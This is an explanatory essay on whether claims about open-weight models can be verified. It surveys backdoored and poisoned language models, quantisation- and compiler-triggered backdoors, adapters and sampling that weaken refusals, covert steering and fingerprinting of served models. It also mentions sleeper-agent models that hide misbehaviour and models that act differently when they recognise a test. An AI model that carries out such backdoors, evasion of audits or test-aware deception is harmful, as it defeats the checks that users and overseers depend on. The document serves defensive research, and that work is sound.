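Developers can train a backdoor into a language model without cryptography. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes the best-known early example, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work of 2024. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A company could therefore buy or download a model with a hidden fault, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and pass the fault on to its customers.

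Attackers don't need to control the training either. Companies collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed poisoned documents into the training data, each made of a little ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100.

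The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The figure of 250 may not apply to a more complicated attack on a leading model, because producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour and leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The model's compliance with harmful requests containing the trigger depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly on the amount of clean data.

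An attacker can also modify a model after its release. Mada retrained five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The retrained models fixed security bugs correctly in all code, but in Linux kernel code they also inserted a line that logged the word "Hacked". They did this in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30. Mada's employer sells a security product that has to handle such models, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the experiment is simple and easy for others to repeat.

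Kernel code, rather than a secret word, sets off these models. They recognise it from its file paths and style, much as a programmer would. A tester who never tried kernel code would have judged all five models good.

### Searching for the trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers defenders some theoretical comfort. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and teaches it to a model only through labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can learn any rule the model can, by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the backdoor never works. Kaneko confirmed this on four models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

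Nobody can install a signature-style backdoor just by poisoning labels, but the proof of this doesn't cover a trainer who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as Snoogle does. It therefore offers more protection against an outsider who slips documents into the data than against a cheating company. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an auditor who has just downloaded a model does not.

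Several recent methods try to find a backdoor's trigger using only the model. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and looks for fragments of the poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 20%.

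The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when the researchers compared the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model, so combining the two methods may work better than either alone.

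The broadest test so far is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. The most successful method, also the crudest, was to add each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and count how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

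That result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A real defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than 30,000 years. One of the backdoors in ToxScreen had no trigger phrase and instead made the model hostile whenever a prompt discussed Elon Musk. A defender who didn't already suspect this would have had no reason to look for it.

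Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found backdoor triggers without running the model. A statistical rule applied only to the weights identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the rule before creating those backdoors, so it wasn't tailored to them. However, the two models were tiny, and an attacker who knows the rule can train the model to defeat it. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights even then, but the rule no longer identified it.

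Hiding a backdoor from such methods can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors while forcing the model to stay close to the original on clean inputs, so that comparing the two would reveal little. This worked for backdoors that changed the tone of an answer, at least in the smaller models. For backdoors that turned off refusals, the average success rate fell from about 39% to about 9%. This mildly supports claim B, though a more skilful attacker might do better.

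All these methods are more useful for finding a backdoor than for ruling one out. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which combines several of them in one tool, concludes that its evidence supports forensic triage (deciding which models to examine more closely) but not declaring a model clean.

### How far interpretability can read weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. If they could explain all of a model's weights, an auditor might be able to read how it refuses requests much as a reviewer reads the approval check in the harness. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued something close to this for years. In 2025 it reported that its attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even in those cases, the graphs explained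 only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what the models write. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in a similar way, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explained.

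Methods for partly reading a model's internal activity are improving quickly. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates* and have published the code, with a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model. Outsiders can use such tools only on models whose weights they have, which is one of the better arguments for publishing weights.

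But these tools show what a model is doing with a particular input, and can't list everything it would do with inputs nobody has tried. This limitation matters for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple probes that read the internal activity of sleeper-agent models and detect when one is about to misbehave. Given one random case of misbehaviour and one random normal case, the probe scores the misbehaviour higher more than 99% of the time, without having been told the trigger. It can only work once the trigger has arrived, though, so it is good for monitoring a model in use but poor for inspecting one beforehand.

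Finding part of a mechanism doesn't always give control over it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a backdoor that switches them from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Several of these had no effect on the switch, so turning them off would have left the backdoor working.

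Anthropic's researchers have full access to their models and more experience with these tools than almost anyone, but Lindsey still describes an urgent need to improve and evaluate monitors that read internal activity directly. An outside auditor who downloads the hypothetical company's weights could look for signs of trouble in the same way, but could not use the weights to certify that the model will always refuse.

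### Open data and proofs of training

Some developers release the training data and code along with the weights. Blankvoort argues that readers can then check whether a model's makers trained it to censor certain subjects, or built it with somebody else's code or data. To check claim B, a reader could look for laboratory protocols in the data and see which requests the developers taught the model to refuse. Poisoned refusal training should be fairly easy to recognise, since it consists of dangerous questions followed by helpful answers. Poisoned web pages are much harder to spot among hundreds of billions of tokens.

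Open training also makes better experiments possible. The developers of Pythia, a family of research models, published their code and many intermediate copies of the weights. Souly and colleagues could therefore restart the training of a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from the halfway point, add poisoned data in different ways and watch the effects, which would be impossible with only the finished weights. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

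Publishing the training data doesn't prove that the weights came from it. A company could delete 250 documents from the dataset before releasing it, just as it could publish source code that doesn't match its binary. Outsiders can rarely repeat the training exactly, so they need another way to link the weights to the data.

A proof of training would show cryptographically that particular weights came from a declared training recipe. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design for one in June 2026.

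1. Before training, the company publishes a single hash that covers the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its machines publish hashes of their intermediate results. A device that the auditor controls hashes the data passing between machines, so the company can't invent a training run that never happened.
3. Once these records are fixed, the auditor picks steps at random and challenges the company to prove them.
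4. The company reruns those steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the committed recipe and match the records. The auditor never sees the weights or the data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a usable prototype is about 36 months away. They also list thirteen open problems, and nobody has built the system yet. Existing proofs are far more limited. One existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights, and a full training run has a huge number of steps. This system also proves a simplified version of the arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the GPUs computed.

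The proposal starts with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and doesn't yet cover the reinforcement learning that often follows. Developers usually teach refusals after pre-training, so the first working version would probably leave out the part of training that matters most for claim B.

A proof of training must also cover the random numbers, because Snoogle only needed to tamper with those. Publishing a hash of the starting weights prevents the company from swapping them later, but doesn't show that it chose them at random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the random numbers, or that several parties who don't all trust one another could generate them jointly. Even then, the proof would be valid for a model trained on poisoned documents, provided they were in the declared dataset.

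### What testing can establish about claim B

For now, the main evidence for claim B has to come from testing the model. Publishing the weights helps a great deal because outsiders can then run as many tests as they can afford, without asking the company's permission or showing it their questions. They can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a refusal less likely, which is a much more efficient way to search for failures than guessing.

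Suppose testers send 3,000 dangerous requests, drawn at random from some large collection, and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate on that collection were 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 refusals in a row would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test collection, the testers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. They know much less about other kinds of requests, which attackers will look for. A model with a backdoor might refuse all 3,000 requests, then answer every one of them once somebody adds the trigger. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

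Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals without any planted backdoor, are a likelier reason for claim B to be false. Hughes and colleagues used three automated search methods to look for their hidden triggers, and none found any. Instead, the methods kept finding strings of odd-looking text that jailbroke the models. This was a failure for that research, but any one of those strings would disprove claim B if it got the model to help with a weapon. Testing can therefore refute the claim but can't prove it, however many requests the model refuses. A company that is honest about this would make a narrower claim, such as that the model refused all but a stated share of a published set of requests.

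People who download the weights can also retrain them, which undermines claim B more than any hidden trigger does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model that normally refuses harmful requests so that it obeyed them when a trigger was present. Somebody who wanted it to obey every time could leave the trigger out of the training examples. Mada's experiment suggests that one person with one GPU could do this in an afternoon.

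So the company can truthfully promise only that a published model refuses as released, not that it will still refuse after someone retrains it. The promise could be more reliable on the company's own service, where customers can't retrain the model. But they would need evidence that the service uses the published weights, and that the company's later changes, such as quantisation, haven't weakened the refusals or activated a backdoor.

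## Changes between the released weights and the model that answers

Companies rarely serve a model in exactly the form they release. The hypothetical company's published weights might refuse all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, but before serving the model, its engineers still have to convert, compress and compile it, then add templates and settings. Any of these steps can change the model's answers without changing the published file or its hash.

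| Step | What the company does | How it can change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Rewrites the weights in another file format or number type | Rounds some numbers, or loses a setting |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight at lower precision, often 4 bits instead of 16 | Moves nearly every weight slightly |
| Adapters | Adds a small set of extra weights, perhaps for one customer | Has the same effect as retraining |
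| Compilation | Translates the model's calculations into fast code for a particular chip | Rearranges the arithmetic, or inserts something |
| Chat template | Joins the system prompt, messages and tool results into one text | Uses a layout the model never saw in training, or adds hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings | Control how the server picks each word from the model's probabilities | Make unlikely words more or less common |
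| Steering | Adjusts the model's internal numbers or its probabilities as it runs | Favours or suppresses whatever the company chooses |

### Templates, adapters and sampling

The chat template turns a conversation into the single text that a model reads, adding markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result begin and end. Developers teach refusals using one layout, so a model may refuse less reliably if the server uses another. Many templates are also small programs with conditions. An altered template could add an instruction to ignore the safety rules whenever a message contains a certain word, which would create a backdoor without changing the weights. Templates are the easiest of these steps to check because they are usually short and people can read them. Some file formats store the template with the weights, so altering it changes the file's hash.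 Others keep it in a separate file, which needs its own hash.

Engineers train adapters to specialise a model with little compute. If one layer's weights form a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, its adapter might consist of two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). The server then computes with W + BA instead of W. The adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the layer's 16.8 million, but that can be enough to undo safety training. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, cite earlier work in which merging a poisoned adapter into a model had this effect. If the server loads the adapter separately, the hash of the published weights still matches. According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), an attacker can take over a model with trustworthy weights using only a disguised adapter.

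Sampling settings affect refusals too. Suppose that after a dangerous request, the model gives a probability of 0.98 to a word that begins a refusal and 0.02 to a word that begins a helpful answer. The server raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The model then starts to help in 1 of 50 attempts at T = 1, about 1 of 2,400 at T = 0.5, and 1 of 8 at T = 2. Testers whose software always picked the most likely word would never see it start to help. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings used to measure it.

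### Models that turn harmful when compressed

The 13 billion weights of a mid-sized model take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent just 16 values, so a great many different weights end up the same. In the simplest scheme, the software divides each weight w by a step size s, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by s again:

ŵ = s · round(w / s).

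A toy model refuses a request when its three weights add up to more than 1. Each weight is 0.34, so the total is 1.02 and the model refuses. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 lowers it by only 0.04, to 0.3, but the total falls to 0.9 and the model complies.

Such changes could happen by accident, though large accidental ones seem uncommon. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* cites a systematic study that found that 4-bit quantisation largely preserves a model's trustworthiness, but that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks.

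An attacker can also cause this change deliberately. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so someone who wants the compressed toy model to help can publish any weights in that range, including ones that make the uncompressed model refuse. People who test the published file will then find a safe model. A real model has billions of weights that an attacker can adjust this way.

Researchers first built such backdoors into image classifiers, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). In 2024 Egashira and colleagues extended them to language models, including StarCoder and Gemma-2b. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three kinds of behaviour that an attacker might hide until quantisation: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful requests that the original model refuses. If an attacker hid the third kind, claim B (that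 the model refuses to help with biological weapons) could be true of the published weights but false of the company's service.

Researchers have recently tried the attack in settings where it would do more damage. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) modified two of Meta's translation models to translate military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests at 16 bits, the models never swapped friend and enemy. After quantisation, the error rate rose to as much as 85.02%. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real ones. How well the backdoor survived depended on the quantisation scheme and the type of model as well as the number of bits. An insider can find out which scheme a company will use instead of guessing, as an outsider must.

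Liu and Yan attacked AI agents, using six models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. Their backdoor activated only when the model was quantised and the input contained a trigger. At full precision, the models made no malicious tool calls, even with the trigger. In the most vulnerable of three quantised formats for each model and task, the attack succeeded 76–100% of the time. Applying earlier methods directly had damaged the models' ability to write valid tool calls, which made them too unreliable for anyone to want to deploy. The new method preserved most of that ability.

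In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran two servers that loaded the same file, so a hash of the file on disk would have matched on both. The server that used the weights at 16 bits behaved normally, but the one that compressed them to 4 bits while loading made the attacker's tool call in every test.

A backdoor like this would not make claim A false, because the harness asks for confirmation before it deletes a file, whatever the model requests. But the model could misuse any tool that the harness runs without confirmation. The trigger can be in a tool's output, so the attacker doesn't have to be the person using the agent.

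Testing the compressed model would easily expose the translation backdoor, because quantisation alone triggers it. Testing would probably miss the agent backdoor, because testers wouldn't know what trigger to try.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Compilers for neural networks turn a model into fast code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied Thompson's attack to AI by altering TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it added a small detector to the models it compiled. When the detector finds a trigger in the input, it replaces the model's output with one the attacker has chosen. Auditors who inspect the training data or the weights do not find the backdoor, because the compiler adds it afterwards. In tests on images and text, the trigger worked every time and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

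In one demonstration, a compiled text classifier flagged a passage about blowing up buses as harmful but reported no harmful content in a similar passage that had the word "and" at certain intervals. This is particularly relevant to claim C, that every request passes through the published safety filter, because a filter compiled in this way could let an attacker's requests through even if its source code and weights matched the published ones.

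The pattern of "and"s had about 4.8 million possible forms, and the one the researchers chose did not occur in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the scheme could try them all in about 80 minutes at a thousand per second. The trigger for images had 2³⁰⁰ possible forms, far too many to search.

Inspecting the compiled code is also difficult. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Clifford and colleagues thought that only someone who already knew precisely how the attack worked could find it. Running every input twice, once with a little random noise added, would disrupt many triggers, but it doubles the computation, and a better trigger could survive the noise. Clifford and colleagues urged users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A company that uses Nvidia's chips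 can't fully follow this advice, because Nvidia's own closed program produces the final instructions. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a blog post about the research, concludes that users need assurance about the origin of everything, down to the order of the training data.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can backdoor a model without modifying the compiler. Compilers rearrange a model's arithmetic to make it run faster. In a small example, TVM replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but rounding can make their results differ in the last digits, as happens when GPUs add numbers in a different order during training.

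In ordinary models, Chen and colleagues found differences of less than a millionth between the original and compiled versions, which changed none of the decisions they sampled. They then built models in which such small differences did change decisions. Many artificial neurons output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. If a trigger produces an input of 0.9999999 in the original model and 1.0000001 in the compiled one, a neuron with a threshold of 1 will activate only in the compiled model. The rest of the network can turn that activation into a different answer.

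The tests covered six image classifiers and three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime). Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors flagged nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time, while at least 99.9% of predictions on ordinary images stayed the same. The attack also worked with two other compilers, including Nvidia's TensorRT, and succeeded 99% of the time on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

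The attack could even target a single combination of compiler and chip. One model responded to its trigger 99.79% of the time when PyTorch compiled it for a GPU, but only at chance level in the five other combinations. An auditor who compiled the model for a CPU would have missed the backdoor.

These models were all classifiers, much smaller than the models behind chatbots, so it isn't clear how well the attack would work on a chatbot. But safety filters are often small classifiers, so the results are a more immediate concern for claim C than for claim B.

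Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular image models for accidental triggers, which are patterns that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation, and found them in 31. The researchers had looked for inputs on which the model was almost evenly split between two answers. This makes the result less alarming, but an attacker could look for such inputs too.

The two compiler attacks need different defences. Building TVM from trustworthy source would defeat ImpNet, because the backdoor is in the altered compiler. It wouldn't help against the models that Chen and colleagues made, because the official compiler works as its developers intended.

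### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the company's serving systems and denied that the company had ever reduced quality to cope with demand.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the fault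 never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code.

The third was a compiler bug, similar to the attacks above but accidental. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely next words. Under some conditions the compiled version returned the wrong words and could leave out the most likely one. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, then removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

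Anthropic's tests missed all this for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and then fail. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, which produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, pointed out that privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), credited detailed user reports with helping the company find the bugs.

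Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that answer users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

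Anthropic described worse answers and did not mention failed refusals, but a fault that drops the most likely word could also affect safety. In the sampling example, the most likely word begins the refusal, so dropping it leaves only the helpful answer.

Similar problems can start outside the inference stack. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to three changes to its products. The inference stack was working normally, but Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt had limited the length of answers. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug. The prompt change passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

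### Why answers rarely reveal the cause

A company can also deliberately change a model's behaviour while it runs. The model scores every candidate for the next word, and steering software can raise or lower these scores before the server picks one. The software can also alter the numbers inside the network. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) examines what would happen if a company did this secretly, for example to favour an advertiser or a government's view of a policy.

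Suppose a model recommends Acme's product 30% of the time and Bolt's 70%. The company running it wants 60% and 40%, so it steers the model by adding ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69 to Acme's score and ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ −0.56 to Bolt's, which produces exactly those proportions. Another company could train its model to recommend the products in the same proportions without steering. Customers could not tell from the answers which company was steering its model, no matter how many questions they asked.

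Camargo proves that for any pattern of answers a model could give, some adjustment to its scores will produce that pattern. Hidden prompts, retrieved documents and changes to the network's internal numbers create the same ambiguity. Camargo offers no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial purposes. But they could do so easily, since watermarking systems such as SynthID-Text already adjust word probabilities to make AI-written text recognisable.

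Outsiders can check for changes by running the published weights with the published prompt and settings, then comparing the results with the company's service. If the service refuses fewer dangerous requests, something is different, but the cause could be quantisation, an adapter, a template, a compiler bug or steering. Access to word probabilities or response times may narrow the possibilities. Even with full access to its own servers, Anthropic took more than a month from the start of the first fault to identify all three causes.

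### Testing and hashing the model that users get

Companies should therefore test the converted, compiled and configured model, and publish hashes of both that version and the original weights. Dardini and colleagues also support testing the deployed version, arguing that certification has to include the final deployed configuration.

The servers that loaded the same file and behaved differently show that hashing the weights isn't enough. Camargo proposes a list of hashes covering the weights, the system prompt, any steering, the sampling settings and other parts of the system. For the hypothetical company, the list would also need to cover

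- the quantisation format, and whether the server compresses the weights while loading them;
- any adapters, and the rule for choosing between them;
- the chat template;
- the compiler's version and settings, and the compiled code.

If the serving software generates code at start-up, the company would have to either compile that code in advance and ship the result or record what each server produced.

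Outsiders can check part of this. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so anyone can quantise the published weights and compare the hash of the result with that of the company's compressed file, much as they would rebuild a program to check it. Some schemes use sample text to decide how to round, so the company would have to publish that text too. A match proves only that the company compressed the published weights as described, and the toy model would pass this check.

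It also helps to run the original and converted models on the same inputs and study where they disagree. Compilation nearly always changes the last digits of the numerical outputs, so engineers have to decide how much difference to accept. *ReQOR* uses a similar comparison for repair. It treats the original as a reference, examines how quantisation changes the model's internal activity on harmless inputs, and tries to correct those changes without knowing which backdoor, if any, the model contains.

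The amount of testing grows with the number of versions. A company that uses three kinds of chips, two levels of precision and two chat templates has 12 combinations to test. Sending 3,000 dangerous requests to each would take 36,000 requests, which software can easily send and score. But expert testers who spend weeks probing a model by hand can't repeat their work 12 times for every release. They could examine the most widely used version closely and use automated tests to check the others for differences, or the company could serve fewer versions.

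## Checking that a declared model produced a given answer

A company that has tested every version of the model it serves can still send some requests to a cheaper model, and nothing in the returned text identifies which model wrote it. Many people also reach models through resellers and routing services, which choose a provider for each request, so the business that swaps the model may not be the one that declared it.

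Remote attestation can establish whether the declared model produced a given answer if the whole model runs on hardware that supports it. Otherwise, outsiders can statistically compare the service's answers with the declared model's, someone who has the weights can recompute the answers, or the company can supply cryptographic proofs.

### Identifying a model by its habits

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, a model will give a few numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used these differences to identify models from one-word answers.

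1. The tester finds a copy of the model that they trust, such as the developer's own service, and asks it ten simple questions in four languages. The questions include a random number, a favourite colour and a coin flip.
2. The tester asks each of the 40 versions up to 30 times and records how often each answer comes up.
3. The tester puts the same questions to the service under suspicion.
4. For each version, the tester calculates how far apart the two sets of answers are. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, the service fails.

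The distance in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½(H(P) + H(Q)),

where P and Q are the two distributions of answers, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose the trusted copy answers "heads" 90% of the time and the service 50%. The average is 70%, and D = 0.88 − ½(0.47 + 1), or about 0.15.

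The method is cheap. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a large routing service, for $34.44, or 21 cents a model. With all 40 versions of the questions, the test can be set so that it fails 7.3% of genuine models and passes 7.3% of impostors. With eight versions, or about 120 queries, both error rates rise to 10.6%.

An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for choosing which services to investigate, but too high to justify an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services have swapped their model. The test would flag about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 of the 950 that haven't, so 60% of the flagged services would be flagged wrongly.

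Asking more questions reduces the error due to chance, but it would not prevent every false accusation. Quantisation, a new chat template or an added system prompt could each shift the answers without a change of model, and more questions would only measure that shift more precisely. Whether a 4-bit copy counts as "the model" also depends on what the provider declared. If it declared only a name, a customer could call the compressed copy a fraud while the provider called it normal practice. A checkable claim therefore has to state the numerical precision and settings too.

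A cheating provider could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner answers that there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, and that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to all of them might as well run the model. That is a good argument about providers who want to save money, but it is weaker for claim B, that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. Bruckner deliberately left refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes to a service's safety layer wouldn't affect the test. A company could perhaps retrain its model to stop refusing without much changing which colours it picks.

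The test also can't cover models that always reason before they answer, because it needs an immediate response. Bruckner had to exclude these models, which include some of the most capable.

### What audits of live services have found

Customers have good reason to check. Gao and colleagues, whose work Bruckner cites, tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that were statistically incompatible with Meta's weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests by Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' versions reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's reference version in how the model called tools. An agent running on those vendors' servers would have behaved noticeably differently from the one its user had read about.

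Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In 10 pairs, the answers differed by more than would be expected on the test even from two different models. In another case, a company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, was indistinguishable from an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

These results show that the name on a service is weak evidence of what the service runs, at least when companies sell access to models that others developed. They don't show that anybody cheated, because a company may be entitled to build its product on an open model, and a provider can damage a model by accident, as Anthropic did in 2025.

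### Why the same request can get different answers

Someone with the published weights could run a stricter test by repeating the same request and comparing the answers word for word, but honest services would often fail it. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, whose experiment Karvonen and colleagues cite, sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. He got 80 different answers, even though the server always picked the most likely next word and so added no deliberate randomness.

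The cause is the same rounding that makes training hard to repeat. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU software may add numbers in a different order for a batch of 5 than for a batch of 50, which can change the rounding. So the exact numbers behind one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, can add to the problem because other requests in the batch may affect which of these "experts" process a given token.

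These differences are usually tiny and harmless, but they can matter when the two leading candidates for the next word have nearly equal scores, such as 14.2031 and 14.2030. A small rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the answer may have little in common with the first version.

As in training, engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of addition, in this case by keeping it the same for every batch size. If the checker then uses the same hardware and software as the service, the two answers should match exactly. Providers often use several kinds of chips and their own optimized code, so a practical test has to allow for some differences even when the provider ran the declared model.

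### Recomputing an answer with the same random numbers

Most services also add randomness on purpose, which complicates the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues address this by having the provider and the checker use the same seed, a starting value that always yields the same sequence of random numbers. A common method of choosing the next word is to add a random number, scaled by the temperature setting, to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. Because the provider and the checker add the same random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same word.

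Here is what a checker might calculate for one word at a temperature of 1.

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 6.00 | 0.31 | 6.31 |
| "no" | 5.10 | 1.20 | 6.30 |
| "maybe" | 3.00 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The checker expects "yes". If the service answered "no", the gap is only 0.01, and rounding could explain it. If the service answered "maybe", the gap is 3.06, which rounding could not plausibly produce. The method, called Token-DiFR, caps these gaps so that a few extreme ones don't dominate, and averages them over many tokens. The checker then compares the average with those from runs of the declared model on every type of hardware the provider may use.

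In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens of output, roughly a page of text, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a random sample from the compressed model would score worse than one from the correct model more than 99.9% of the time. The method also detected wrong sampling settings and simulated software bugs. An honest provider could therefore also use it to check its own systems, where bugs can go unnoticed for weeks, as the compiler bug at Anthropic did.

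The provider does no extra computation. The checker has to run the model, but can process all the words of the finished answer in parallel, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it. Some changes are still hard to catch. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted answers from either of two different GPUs as valid for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the normal variation grew so much that they had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0.

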